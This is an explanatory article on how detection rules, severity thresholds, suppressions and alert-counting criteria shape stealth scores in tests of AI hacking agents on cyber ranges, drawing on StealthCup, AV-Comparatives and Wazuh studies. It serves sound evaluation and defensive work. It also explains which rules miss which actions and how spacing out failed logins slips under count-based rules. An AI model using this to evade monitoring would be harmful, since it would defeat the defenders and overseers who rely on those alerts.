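# How detection rules and their tuning shape stealth results for AI attackers

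## How an attacker's action becomes an alert

Companies and public bodies run monitoring software that records activity on their networks. When a record matches a known sign of attack, the software raises an alert, a notice that an event may be malicious. An intruder who sets off no alerts has more time to steal or break things, so people who assess AI models for hacking ability want to know both whether a model can get in and how well it avoids detection. In the usual test, they place an AI agent (a model that can issue commands by itself) in a cyber range, an isolated network that resembles a real one. The agent makes many complete attempts at the attack, called runs, and the testers count the alerts. A stealth score is any number that measures how far the attacker went unnoticed. A common one is the share of runs without a counted alert.

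Several steps lie between an attacker's command and the alert that the assessor counts, and the assessor influences all of them.

### Where the rules run

Most alerts come from detection rules. A detection rule is a condition on telemetry, which is the record of events such as processes, logins and connections. When an event meets the condition, the rule raises an alert. Writing these rules is a specialty called detection engineering. According to *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), this work is hard because every organization has a different mix of machines and cloud services, and because analysts have to keep refining a rule against real data before it works.

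Detection rules run in more than one place. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each computer that records activity, raises alerts and may block actions. Network intrusion detection systems, such as the open-source Snort, examine the traffic between computers. A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers logs from the whole network and runs its own rules on them. The alerts go to the security operations center (SOC), the team that reads them and responds. A cyber range often has no SOC, so the assessor's method of counting alerts takes the team's place.

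### One command, step by step

PsExec is a free Microsoft tool that starts a program on another computer. MITRE ATT&CK's *PsExec* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and tools, records that both IT administrators and attackers use it, and lists it among the tools used in the 2025 wiper attacks on Poland. *Microsoft PsExec*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also describes it as an administration tool and warns of misuse. PsExec is a good test case because the command alone doesn't show whether an administrator or an attacker typed it.

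The first step is logging. PsExec writes a small program to a shared folder on the target computer and starts it there through a temporary Windows service. This leaves several traces in different logs. The rule *PsExec Service Installation* (Patzke, 2017) checks the Windows system log, which records service installations. A related rule, *PsExec Service File Creation* (Patzke, 2017), needs records of new files, so it will never fire if the assessor collects only the system log. Some logs also stay off until an administrator turns them on.

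Next, a rule has to match. Many public rules are written in Sigma, an open format whose rules can be converted to the query languages of many SIEMs. SigmaHQ, the project behind the main public collection of more than 3,000 rules, compares Sigma's role for log files to Snort's for network traffic. The example below simplifies the rule *PsExec Service Execution* (Patzke, Adjailia and Roth, 2017) and adds a filter to show how one works.

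```yaml
title: Program started remotely with PsExec
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection:
    Image: 'C:\Windows\PSEXESVC.exe'
  filter:
    User: 'CORP\helpdesk'
  condition: selection and not filter
level: medium
falsepositives:
  - Legitimate administrative tasks
```

- `title` is the name that an analyst sees on the alert.
- `logsource` states what kind of telemetry the rule needs, here the records of programs starting on Windows.
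- `detection` holds the actual test. `selection` matches the helper program that PsExec starts on the target computer, `filter` matches the helpdesk's account, and `condition` combines the two: alert on the helper program unless the helpdesk started it.
- `level` is the severity level, the seriousness that the rule's author assigns to its alerts. Sigma has five: informational, low, medium, high and critical.
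- `falsepositives` is a note to analysts about harmless causes. It has no effect on matching.

A rule in a library does nothing until someone switches it on. In Wazuh, an open-source security platform, a rule produces findings only after a user adds it to a "detector", according to Wazuh's *Rules*. The rules that are on during a test make up the rule set. ASGARD Manual's *Sigma*, a guide to one commercial tool for managing such rules, advises against enabling every rule and suggests starting with the critical rules, then the high ones, and adding medium rules one at a time after testing each. An assessor who follows this advice starts with the PsExec rule above switched off.

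When an enabled rule matches, its alert carries a severity level. Elastic, which makes a SIEM, describes low alerts as interesting but generally not security incidents. It says medium alerts require investigation, high alerts require it immediately, and critical alerts very likely mean an incident. In practice, the ratings are less firm than these definitions suggest. For PsExec, Patzke's file rule is rated low and the process rule medium. A third rule, Bencherchali's *PSEXEC Remote Execution File Artefact*, is rated high and looks for a different file that the tool leaves on the target. A single command can therefore raise a low, a medium and a high alert.

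Rule authors also assign different severities to nearly identical behavior. Elastic rates *Suspicious Process Execution via Renamed PsExec Executable* medium, with a risk score of 47, whereas Roth rates *Renamed PsExec Service Execution* high for almost the same condition. The vendor ManageEngine distributes the rule by Patzke and colleagues with its own label, "Trouble", which has no obvious place on the five-step scale. These differences can affect results because assessors usually count an alert as a detection only if its severity reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is high, the medium PsExec alert appears on the screen but doesn't change the score.

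A suppression may remove the alert before that. Suppression means muting a rule, or its alerts for certain hosts, users or programs, usually because the rule fires on benign activity (the ordinary work of users, administrators and programs). The filter in the example is a suppression written into the rule. Elastic also lets a team mute matches with "exceptions", which are kept outside the rule's query, and share one list of exceptions among many rules. Even a complete published list of enabled rules may therefore not show whether the PsExec rule could have fired for the account that the agent took over.

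Some rules then group events before raising an alert. A login rule, for example, might alert only after one user has failed to log in ten times in five minutes. Other rules work in layers. In Elastic's "building block" arrangement, low-risk matches produce hidden alerts, and a further rule raises a visible alert when enough hidden ones accumulate. Grouping can therefore turn many matches into one alert, or make several events visible to an analyst when each alone would be too minor to show. An assessor who reports a number of alerts has to say which layer they come from. Elastic also caps its PsExec rule at 100 alerts each time the rule runs, which would only matter for a very noisy agent.

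Last, somebody may read the alert. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of SOC logs that found 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, belonged to true attacks. A medium-severity alert about an administration tool could easily wait a long time in that queue, and a team can set its SIEM to send notifications only for high-severity alerts. A test without a SOC measures whether an alert existed, but not whether anyone would have noticed it.

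### What the assessor's counting adds

Even with every setting fixed, the assessor still has to connect alerts to actions. Prinos and Brush faced this problem when they tested a commercial automated attacker, NodeZero, against Microsoft Defender, a widely used EDR product. One Defender rule covers programs that start through PsExec or through WMI, Windows' built-in remote-management interface. The attacker issued 66 relevant commands and the rule fired 47 times. Dividing the two counts gives a detection rate of 71%. But none of the 47 events fell within 60 seconds of a matching command, so an assessor who requires an alert within that time would record 0%.

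Neither figure is reliable on its own. Defender reports these events at most once an hour for each process, so the rule may have fired more often than was logged. A rule can also fire on the wrong processes, as Prinos and Brush found with a companion rule against credential theft. It fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows system activity, while the attacker made 370 attempts of the kind it was meant to catch. A simple tally would have counted the false alerts as successful detections.

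### A score for an agent and a configuration

The rule set, thresholds, suppressions, log sources and product settings together form the detection configuration. The central point of the subject fits on one line:

P(counted alert) = f(action, detection configuration)

For a single rule the function is roughly a product of the steps above:

P(counted alert) = P(logged) × P(rule matches) × P(alert reaches threshold) × P(not suppressed)

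where each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Say that process logs arrive from nine in ten computers, the medium PsExec rule is on, medium alerts count, and suppressions cover a third of the accounts that an attacker might use. A PsExec command on a random computer, from a random account, then raises a counted alert with probability 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 2/3 = 0.6. Three such commands, each from a fresh computer and account, all go uncounted with probability 0.4³, or about 6%. Now raise the threshold to high. The third factor drops to zero, and this rule misses all three commands with certainty. The attack is the same in both cases.

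(Real actions are rarely independent. If the agent works from one account throughout, the suppression either covers all three commands or none, and the 6% becomes about 33%.)

A stealth score therefore depends on both the agent and the configuration. It also depends on the range and the task, but assessors normally report those. Changing the configuration can change how agents rank, as well as raise or lower all their scores. For example, suppose two agents each complete ten runs. Agent A often uses PsExec but seldom does anything that a high-severity rule would catch. Agent B triggers fewer alerts overall, but they are serious.

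| | Runs with any alert at medium or above | Runs with an alert at high or above | Score if medium counts | Score if only high counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 1 | 40% | 90% |
| Agent B | 4 | 4 | 60% | 60% |

B is the stealthier agent at one threshold and A at the other, by a wide margin. Which one is stealthier overall depends on how much weight someone decides to give a medium alert.

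A report that names only the product therefore leaves its configuration unknown. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint has more than 100 baseline settings. Prinos and Brush point out that even if each were a plain on-off switch, there would be over 10³⁰ possible configurations. They complain that some research on EDR performance doesn't disclose its defensive configurations. The MITRE Engenuity evaluations, the industry's best-known public tests, run emulated attacks against vendors' products. Their published results also omit the specific policy changes that vendors make to improve their scores.

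Papers on AI attackers also tend to name the detection product without describing its configuration. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) measured how long AI attackers went undetected on a range with Wazuh 4.3.10. Its main text mentions "level-10 alerts" but lists no rule set, threshold or suppressions. If a second lab tested a newer model against "Wazuh" and got longer times, readers would naturally credit the model, even though the second lab may have had fewer rules on. Some scores don't use detection rules. In *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), three AI judges grade the record of the agent's actions, so a report needs to disclose the judges and their grading instructions instead.

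### Two questions that need different configurations

An assessor might want to know whether a particular kind of organization, such as a regional hospital with a small IT team, would notice a given agent. They might also want to compare two agents, such as a new model and its predecessor, to see which is quieter. People tend to confuse these questions, and a configuration that suits one can be useless for the other.

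For the hospital, the configuration has to resemble what such a hospital runs, including the gaps: its usual log sources, the rules its team would leave on, the suppressions its own software would force, and a realistic limit on how many alerts the team can read. A product with default settings is a poor substitute. Microsoft's guidance, as Prinos and Brush summarize it, is to start every policy in a mode that only records, watch the false alerts for 30 days, and add exclusions for the organization's own applications before blocking anything. An established configuration thus contains at least a month of local history. A new cyber range with no users has none, so it resembles an organization that has just installed its security software. Tuning also follows local needs, so no single "enterprise" configuration exists, and the answer for the hospital will not carry over to a bank.

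Realism matters less when comparing agents. Both agents need the same configuration, and it must be sensitive enough to separate them. Under the hospital's settings, with only critical alerts counted, both agents may well score 100%, and the assessor can't tell which is quieter. If the assessor instead switches on every rule and counts every alert, every run may trigger at least one alert, leaving both agents at 0%. It is better to collect telemetry broadly, keep alerts of every severity, and choose the threshold after the runs. The assessor can then check whether the ranking changes with the threshold, as it did for agents A and B.

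## Choosing the rule set

An assessor can pick the threshold after the runs but should choose the rule set before the first one. A SIEM can often run extra rules over saved telemetry later, but the rules in a commercial EDR product mostly work live, so a rule that was off during a run produces no alerts to count. Choosing the rule set starts with describing the organization that the range represents.

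The assessor needs a more specific description of the organization than "a hospital" to work out which rules it would run. The regional hospital, for example, might have a Windows network with a few Linux servers, email in the cloud, one EDR product, a SIEM that a contractor installed, and an IT team of five that has never written a detection rule. This hospital would run its vendors' rules and perhaps a public collection, whereas a large bank would also have its own rules. The assessor then lists every rule that such an organization could plausibly have, decides which to switch on, and confirms that each one receives the logs it needs.

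### What is on after installation

The obvious choice is to install the product and leave it alone. Unfortunately, "default settings" means very different things in different products.

Elastic offers over 1,000 prebuilt rules for its SIEM, but only a few are on by default, such as the one that passes on alerts from Elastic's own endpoint software. To start, Elastic advises customers to keep only high- and critical-severity rules whose data they already collect, and to drop building-block rules. In most environments this leaves 30 to 80 rules, or at most 8% of the catalogue. Elastic then advises narrowing the list to two or three types of attacker goal, such as stealing credentials, and waiting at least two weeks before adding medium-severity rules.

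Wazuh, by contrast, installs with a built-in set of rules, according to its *Default rules*. Wazuh's *Rules classification* grades rules from 0 to 16, and by default the software raises an alert for level 3 and above. Level 3 includes successful logins. A new Wazuh server can therefore raise an alert for a routine login, while a new Elastic SIEM without the endpoint software would probably raise none during a serious attack. If any alert counts as detection, the same agent could score 0% for stealth against Wazuh and 100% against Elastic SIEM, both at default settings.

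Suricata, an open-source network intrusion detection system, takes its rules from separate collections. The best known is Emerging Threats, from the security company Proofpoint. Readers therefore learn little from "Suricata with default rules" unless the assessor also names the collection and its date.

SigmaHQ sorts its rules into packages by severity and by status, a label for how mature a rule is. Rules labeled "testing" or "stable" are at least half a year old and have no reported false positives. Several engineers have reviewed the "experimental" rules and checked them against harmless logs, but these rules are otherwise mostly untested.

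| SigmaHQ package | Status | Severity | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Testing, stable | High, critical | General attack techniques |
| Core+ | Testing, stable | Medium and above | General attack techniques |
| Core++ | Experimental and above | Medium and above | General attack techniques |
| Emerging Threats add-on | Experimental and above | Medium and above | Specific attackers or exploits |
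| All rules | Experimental and above | Medium and above | Both of these types |

SigmaHQ recommends Core for beginners and warns that "All rules" needs heavy tuning. The name is also wrong, as SigmaHQ admits: the package leaves out low-severity rules and the hunting rules, which analysts use to search for suspicious activity and which SigmaHQ advises against using for alerts. For the PsExec example, this means that the low-severity file rule is in no package at all and the medium process rule is outside Core. Only the high-severity rule could be in Core, if its status qualifies. (The Emerging Threats add-on, confusingly, is a different thing from the Suricata collection.)

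The rules in a package also change between releases, while its name stays the same. SigmaHQ's *Release r2026-04-01* (2026) added more than 50 rules, including two for NetExec, a tool that attackers use on Windows networks. It lowered the severity of two PowerShell rules, one to medium, which excludes it from Core, and the other to low, which excludes it from every package. An agent that relies on NetExec might trigger fewer alerts in March than in May, even if its behavior is the same.

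Even a single rule can vary a lot between versions. Elastic (2025) describes a rule for network activity by unfamiliar programs. In December 2023, its first version averaged 4,660 alerts a month and its fifth averaged 298. By February 2024, customers were running seven different versions, so a rule's name isn't enough to identify which version was used.

### Who wrote the rules

Vendors write rules for thousands of customers at once, and false alerts are a serious problem for them. Elastic deals with this by keeping two separate collections of rules. Its more than 1,000 endpoint rules can stop a program outright, so Elastic aims for them to raise alerts on fewer than 1% of computers. The SIEM rules cover a wider range of activity, and Elastic describes many of the low-severity ones as "noisy by design" and expects customers to tune them. An assessor who uses only the endpoint rules gets fairly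 trustworthy alerts, but probably few about ambiguous activity, such as someone misusing an administrator's tool.

A second laboratory can download the same community rules as Sigma files and convert them for a different SIEM, which it can't do with a commercial product's hidden rules. Community rules still need local adjustment, and SigmaHQ includes some "placeholder" rules that have no definite meaning until a user fills in local details. Public rules may also be in an AI model's training data, but I don't think that is a reason to discard them, since human attackers can read them too.

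In theory, local rules fit the organization best. The best evidence on how they perform against attackers trying to avoid detection comes from a competition.

### StealthCup

In *StealthCup*, Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) invited professional penetration testers and academics to attack a network while raising as few alerts as possible. The 52 participants formed 12 teams, nine of them from security companies. All the attackers were human, but the setup is close to what someone assessing AI models would build.

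Each team got its own copy of a 13-server network that connected an office to a simulated industrial plant. Four operators from the energy and transport sectors had checked the design for realism. The teams started on a machine inside the office network. Their first goal was to create an administrator account that controlled the office's Windows domain, and their second was to make a simulated pump controller cause a chemical spill. The organizers ran all security products in detect-only mode, so the products raised alerts but blocked nothing.

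Every alert cost points, and the lowest total won:

penalty = sum over products and severities of (weight × number of alerts)

The organizers chose separate weights for each product because products use severity labels differently. The penalty per alert, from critical down to low severity, was 50, 3, 1 or 0.05 points in Wazuh and 500, 30, 20 or 10 in Suricata. One low Suricata alert therefore carried the same penalty as 200 low Wazuh alerts. Different weights could easily have changed the ranking.

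Teams saw their alerts almost live. They could also reset the network and their penalty. The first reset had no consequence, but later ones incurred a rising multiplier. Passwords and usernames changed with each reset, but the weaknesses stayed the same. To enter a score, a team froze its penalty and submitted a description of its actions. Eight teams reached the office goal. The only team the organizers credited with both goals came last for stealth in the office contest.

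Seven configurations watched the attacks:

- Wazuh with its default rules
- Wazuh with custom rules for this network
- Suricata with Emerging Threats and a public set of hunting rules
- Suricata with custom rules for this network
- a commercial EDR product at default settings, in two versions
- a commercial network product at default settings

Before the event, the organizers tested their own planned attacks and wrote Wazuh and Suricata rules for them. With the custom rules on, every planned attack was detected in these tests. In the competition, the teams brought their own tools and combined the steps in their own ways, and 11 of the 32 attack techniques they used raised no alert in any of the seven configurations. These techniques went undetected even though the organizers had known the planned attacks in advance, which a hospital's IT team would not.

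The figure of 11 counts only what all seven configurations missed, so any single configuration may have missed many more. We also can't tell from it how much the custom rules added to the defaults.

The results for false alerts are more detailed. In their abstract, Kern and colleagues write that the open-source systems had false-positive rates above 90%, and that the commercial tools raised fewer false positives but missed more attacks. Their breakdown for three teams only partly supports the first claim:

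| Configuration | Team 2 | Team 6 | Team 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wazuh, default | 94.8% | 95.3% | 67.9% |
| Wazuh, custom | 93.2% | 92.8% | 68.0% |
| Suricata, Emerging Threats and hunting rules | 0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Suricata, custom | 0% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Commercial EDR, both versions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Commercial network product | 26.7% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

Only Wazuh exceeded 90%, and only for two of the three teams. Suricata did better on this measure than the commercial network product, although simple fractions such as 33.3% and 22.2% suggest that the commercial product raised very few alerts in total. Custom rules barely changed Wazuh's figures, probably because most of its false alerts came from harmless events such as logins, which the default rules already reported.

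"False-positive rate" also has an unusual meaning here. It is the share of alerts that the researchers judged benign, so it depends on the attacker as well as the rules. If ordinary activity raises 90 alerts and the attacker adds 5, the rate is 95%. With the same rules and ordinary activity, a clumsier attacker who adds 40 alerts brings it down to 69%. A competition that rewards stealth will therefore tend to raise the rate. The lack of simulated users would tend to lower it, because a working office would have produced many more harmless events.

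I would be careful about using the 11 missed techniques as a baseline for AI agents. The researchers matched alerts to the descriptions of the teams' final runs. The teams had practiced for hours with live feedback before those runs, so an agent that gets one attempt and never sees the alerts has a harder task. Many of the attacks also came from a machine that the endpoint products didn't fully monitor.

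### Rules written by AI

AI models can now write detection rules, so an assessor could add "local" rules to a range without hiring a detection engineer. To test how well this works, Chakraborty and colleagues gave AI agents published threat reports, along with telemetry from staged attacks mixed with ordinary activity. Each agent had to find the relevant report and logs, try out queries, and produce a Sigma rule and a working query for Microsoft's tools.

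Scores ran from 0 to 1, with 65% of the weight on the finished detection and the rest on the steps before it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 16 model configurations in the original paper, at 0.637. It earned 0.372 of the 0.65 available for the finished detection, or 57%. Part of that grade comes from an AI judge's opinion of the Sigma rule, so 57% is not the share of attacks detected. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later scored 0.685, and newer models may well do better. The type of system mattered more than the choice among the top models. Chakraborty and colleagues report that scores fell from 0.585 on Linux computers to 0.282 in the cloud, where a rule often has to connect events from several logs. Microsoft recommends that a person review such rules before anyone uses them.

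Each log source in the test covered only one to three days. That is enough to see whether a rule matches the attack, but not whether it will also fire on a monthly backup or a yearly audit.

For a stealth test, the larger danger is overfitting. ANY.RUN, a company that sells malware analysis tools, offers a feature that writes Sigma rules from the processes, files and network events seen when a sample runs (ANY.RUN, 2025). Such a rule may describe little more than that sample. If an assessor generates rules from an agent's first ten runs and then scores the same ten, the agent will look easier to detect than it is, and the next model, if it behaves differently, will look stealthier by comparison. Rules should come from threat reports or separate practice runs, and they shouldn't change once scoring has started.

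### Why technique labels mislead

An assessor must choose among thousands of rules, and MITRE ATT&CK seems to offer a way to do it. Many rules are labeled with an ATT&CK technique, and Elastic has a view that shows which techniques the enabled rules cover. An assessor might use this view to keep adding rules until every technique is covered.

According to Prinos and Brush, Virkud and colleagues found in 2024 that the rule sets of three vendors, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, covered only about 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's techniques. Those percentages are now out of date. Elastic alone added more than 40 rules for Amazon's cloud in the year to October 2024. But Virkud and colleagues also found that two products can cover the same technique without covering the same real attacks, and this problem remains as rule sets grow.

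An attack technique is a category, and a detection rule labeled with it may match only one tool in that category. For example, PsExec is one of many ways to run a program through a Windows service, but a rule that looks only for PsExec's helper program can carry the label for the whole technique. In StealthCup, the commercial EDR product raised an alert when attackers ran a certain Windows command through one tool, but not through another. A coverage map would have marked the technique as covered in both cases.

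Suppose a rule set has labels for half of all techniques, and its rules match 30% of the forms attackers use for each labeled technique. If every form is equally common, the rule set matches 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of attacker actions, although the map shows 50% coverage.

Later measurements count different things, so they don't form a trend. StealthCup's seven configurations together raised alerts for 21 of 32 techniques, or 66%, in attacks that people carried out. Elastic aims to detect at least 99% of the malware samples it collects. An AI agent that logs in with stolen passwords and uses the network's own tools may never run a malware sample, so meeting that target would be little evidence that Elastic would detect the agent.

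### Confirming the logs

A rule that receives no events may still appear to be working in the list of enabled rules. Elastic advises customers to list only the data sources that are arriving now, not those they plan to add. For example, its Linux rule "Kernel Driver Load" uses an add-on that records requests to the operating system's kernel, and "Potential Persistence via File Modification" needs a separate file-monitoring add-on. Without these add-ons, an assessor can enable both rules and get no alerts from either.

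The best way to check that each rule works is to trigger it on purpose. Elastic publishes small scripts that imitate attacker behavior, and it aims to have one for every endpoint rule. The assessor can run one of these scripts, or take a harmless action that meets the rule's condition, and wait for the alert. If 60 rules are on but only 45 can be made to fire, the effective rule set is those 45. The check should cover every type of computer in the range, because a rule may receive logs from the servers but not from the laptops.

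Some rules need a record of past activity to compare new events against. The noisy Elastic rule mentioned earlier reacts to programs that haven't run before in that environment, and on a freshly built range every program is new. The vendors Darktrace and ExtraHop declined to take part in StealthCup because their products need about 500 devices to learn what is normal. On a small, new range, an assessor should either leave such rules out or let ordinary activity run for a while first.

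### Three reference profiles

No single rule set answers every question, but three reference profiles cover most needs.

| Profile | What is on | What it can show | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The rules that are on as shipped | What happens where nobody has adjusted the product | Either way, depending on the product |
| Tuned | Rules adjusted to an alert budget, the number of false alerts a day that the team can handle | Whether a working security team would get a usable alert | Too loud if the tuner knew the attack, too quiet if the tuner muted too much |
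| Full | Every available rule, including low-severity, experimental and hunting rules | Whether any of these rules can match the agent's actions | Makes the agent look louder |

The default profile is the easiest to reproduce, and it is common. Prinos and Brush note that the EDR Telemetry Project, which compares what endpoint products record, runs all its tests on default configurations. The default may also be realistic for our hospital. But in a product like Elastic's SIEM, the strict default enables almost no rules, so a stealth score of 100% would be meaningless. For such a product, I would run the vendor's recommended starting selection and label it as such, because it is no longer the product as shipped.

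The tuned profile most closely resembles an established organization's rule set. It also takes the most work, because tuning requires counting false alerts, which requires benign activity on the network. StealthCup's custom configurations aren't tuned in this sense, although Kern and colleagues sometimes call them that. The organizers added rules for attacks they knew about but didn't adjust the configurations to meet a daily limit on false alerts. For two of the three teams, more than nine in ten Wazuh alerts were false, so a real security team would still have had a lot of tuning to do.

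The full profile gives a limit. If it contains every rule from the default profile, and the thresholds and suppressions stay the same, then any run with a counted alert under default normally has one under full too:

stealth score (full) ≤ stealth score (default)

The same holds for the tuned profile if the assessor also adds any local rules to the full profile and tuning only removes alerts. So an agent that raises no alerts under the full profile would also have passed under any selection from those rules.

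A low score under the full profile is weaker evidence, because harmless activity may have raised the alerts. Suppose an agent's own actions raise a counted alert in 20% of runs, and ordinary activity independently does so in 90%. The share of runs with at least one alert is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.1) = 92%, and the stealth score drops from 80% to 8%. The assessor can estimate the background alerts by operating the range without an attacker for the length of a normal run.

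The number of alerts a PsExec command raises depends on the profile. Suppose the three Sigma rules for PsExec all have qualifying status and receive their logs, and one command meets the conditions of all three. If the default profile is Core, the command raises one alert, from the rule rated high. A tuned profile based on Core+ raises two, or none if the team has muted both rules for the account running the command. The full profile raises all three.

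The tuned profile is the natural choice for the question about the hospital, or the default profile if the hospital's IT team would never have tuned anything. The full profile is usually the better start for comparing two agents. An assessor who can do only one set of live runs should also use the full profile, record which rule raised each alert, and drop rules from the count afterwards.

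## Deciding which alerts count as detection

Once the runs are finished, the assessor has a long list of alerts and has to decide which of them amount to detection. There is no standard answer. StealthCup penalized every alert and weighted the severe ones more heavily, while some product tests accept a log entry with no alert at all. Six criteria cover most of the possibilities:

| Criterion | What has to happen | Question it answers |
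|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | The action leaves a record that a defender can search | Could an expert find it by looking? |
| Any alert | At least one alert fires, at any severity | Do the rules match anything the agent did? |
| Severity | An alert reaches a chosen level, such as high | Would the alert get a person's attention? |
| Incident | The software links several alerts into one case | Would an analyst see an attack, or only scattered events? |
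| Correct name | An alert identifies the kind of attack | Would the analyst know what to do next? |
| Timely action | A defender steps in before the agent reaches its goal | Would the attack have failed? |

The table lists the criteria roughly from loosest to strictest, but an attack can meet a stricter one without meeting a looser one. A low-severity alert can identify the attack exactly, and a SIEM can link five low-severity alerts into an incident even though none of them would reach a high severity threshold. Recording each criterion separately is therefore better than keeping a single "detected" column.

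The right criterion depends on the defender. Nobody at the regional hospital with an IT team of five searches the logs for attackers, so the telemetry criterion would credit the hospital with detections that would never happen. The criterion suits a large bank better if the bank has full-time threat hunters, who look for intruders without waiting for an alert.

With six criteria and several severity levels, there is usually some combination that makes the agent look as stealthy, or as easy to detect, as someone wants. The assessor should write down the main criterion before the first run and publish the others alongside it.

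### Alerts and log entries in a product test

The two loosest criteria can give very different results. For its *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), the security software testing lab AV-Comparatives staged a 14-step attack against EDR products from different vendors in March 2026. The attack began with a phishing email to a Windows workstation, moved to a file server and ended on the domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts.

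The lab ran every product in detect-only mode because nobody can reliably build one piece of malware that gets past all of them, and a product that blocked the first file would leave 13 steps untested. Some vendors offer a simple switch for this mode, but others design their products to block automatically, so the lab worked with each vendor on the setup and documented the changes. Vendors could check their own configuration before the test but didn't know what the attack would be. AV-Comparatives warns that companies normally leave blocking on, so the results show what a product can detect, not how well it protects users.

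For each step, the lab recorded whether the product raised an alert and whether its telemetry was good enough for an analyst to find the activity from the central console. (The tables label alerts "Active Response", which is confusing, since the products weren't blocking anything.) G Data's results are in the first of the published reports. AV-Comparatives gives the same table for Sangfor, and AV-Comparatives does so for Bitdefender. Counting the filled circles gives these totals:

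| Product | Steps with an alert | Steps with telemetry | First alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| G Data 365 MXDR | 5 of 14 (36%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | Step 7 |
| Sangfor Athena | 4 of 14 (29%) | 13 of 14 (93%) | Step 7 |
| Bitdefender GravityZone | 11 of 14 (79%) | 14 of 14 (100%) | Step 2 |

Whether Sangfor or G Data looks easier to evade depends on whether log entries count as detection, or only alerts. Of the attacker's 14 steps, 10 triggered no alert from Sangfor and 9 triggered none from G Data, so Sangfor looks easier to evade if only alerts count. Counting log entries as well reverses the order, because only one step then escaped Sangfor, while three escaped G Data.

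To earn the lab's certificate, a product needs "sufficient visibility" into two-thirds of the steps (10 of 14), through either alerts or telemetry. All three products passed, but only Bitdefender would have passed on alerts alone. The lab publishes reports only for products that earn the certificate, so these three can't show how the whole market performs.

AV-Comparatives argues that the difference between an alert and a log entry is one of effort, not detection capability. This is fair for the early steps, because opening a link or downloading a file looks like ordinary office work, and alerts for every instance would soon annoy everyone. But the lab's testers knew which attack they had run and when. An analyst at a real company would have to find the same records without knowing that an attack had happened. That effort is most of what an assessor wants to measure in a stealth test.

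Scoring by run hides these differences. All three products raised at least one alert, so under "any alert" the attacker's stealth score is 0% against each of them. But Bitdefender raised its first alert at step 2, while the other two raised none until the attacker was moving to the file server with a stolen account. None raised an alert at step 14, when the attacker copied password data from the domain controller. An assessor who scores whole runs should at least also report the step of the first alert.

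### Alerts that name the attack

Under a stricter criterion, an alert counts as detection only if the analyst can tell from it what is going on. Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026) tested this with Wazuh in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*. They attacked a deliberately vulnerable web shop with standard hacking tools while a script simulated an ordinary customer, and collected 46,454 Wazuh events.

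For six types of attack, they counted the events that raised any alert at level 3 or above, Wazuh's default threshold. They then counted only those whose rule named the type of attack in its description or labels.

| Type of attack | Events | Any alert | Alert names the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing (brute force) | 702 | 85.8% | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 317 | 36.9% | 17.0% |
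| Web vulnerability scanning | 5,654 | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Broken authentication | 300 | 19.3% | 0% |
| SQL injection | 6,573 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Sensitive data exposure | 26,558 | 9.8% | 8.5% |

The simple average detection rate over the six attack types is about 33% if any alert counts and 6% if the alert must name the attack correctly. The gap is largest for password guessing, which set off about 600 alerts, all of them generic. The paper's abstract gives only the strict figure, that Wazuh's own rules detect 0% of brute-force events, so someone who read only the abstract would think Wazuh had missed the attack completely.

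Alboushy and colleagues defend the strict criterion by arguing that a generic alert doesn't let a team choose the right response. That makes sense for an alert like "Suspicious URL access", but is less convincing for one about repeated failed logins, which most analysts would recognize as password guessing whatever its label. The 0% result therefore partly reflects the wording of Wazuh's rules.

The percentages are also shares of events, not of attacks. Each type of attack in the data comes from a single session. If one alert is enough to catch a session, Wazuh caught six of six under "any alert" and four of six under "correct name", far higher rates than 33% and 6%. The researchers labeled everything that came from an attacking computer during an attack as an attack event, including any harmless page loads, which lowers the percentages.

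Lowering the threshold further would make the result meaningless. The data contain only events that matched some Wazuh rule, because the researchers raised Wazuh's silent level-0 rules to level 1 to keep their output. A threshold of 1 would therefore give 100% detection by construction. The comparison also leaves out the simulated customer, so it can't show how often the generic alerts fire on ordinary shoppers.

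An assessor using this criterion needs a list of acceptable names before the runs start. For a PsExec command, "remote service installation" is arguably a correct description, while "suspicious activity" clearly isn't. Without a list, two graders could read the same alerts and report quite different scores.

### Thresholds inside the rules

The assessor applies the threshold discussed so far to finished alerts. Rules that count events before they fire also have their own thresholds.

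Suppose an agent has 12 failed logins. One rule raises an alert after 10 failures in 10 minutes, and another after 5 failures in 30 minutes.

| Rule | Twelve failures in 6 minutes | Twelve failures, one every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10 minutes | Alert | No alert: at most 3 fall in any 10 minutes |
| 5 in 30 minutes | Alert | Alert at the fifth failure, after 20 minutes |

The agent does the same thing in both columns, only at a different pace. Language models can easily take minutes between commands because of long reasoning, a busy server or a request limit, none of which has anything to do with stealth. If a lab uses only the first rule and tests one model on fast hardware and another on slow hardware, the slower model will appear the more careful attacker.

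This is easy to miss because the final score doesn't show it. The assessor should record the time of every action and report the typical gap between actions along with the stealth score. Including rules with long windows also helps, provided the logs go back far enough.

Alboushy and colleagues built a detector that checks each new event against up to 30 earlier events from the same network address, however long they took, so an attack's pace makes no direct difference. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The history seemed to help a great deal, raising the scores of four tree-based machine-learning models at telling attacks from normal traffic from about 0.705 to between 0.947 and 0.967.

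Those scores are probably too high. All the normal traffic came from one address, and each attack tool had its own. The researchers also split the events at random, so the models trained and tested on pieces of the same sessions and may have partly learned to recognize those sessions. Alboushy and colleagues call the scores an upper bound for new attacks. The general idea that a single web request is often ambiguous, and a series of them much less so, doesn't depend on the exact scores.

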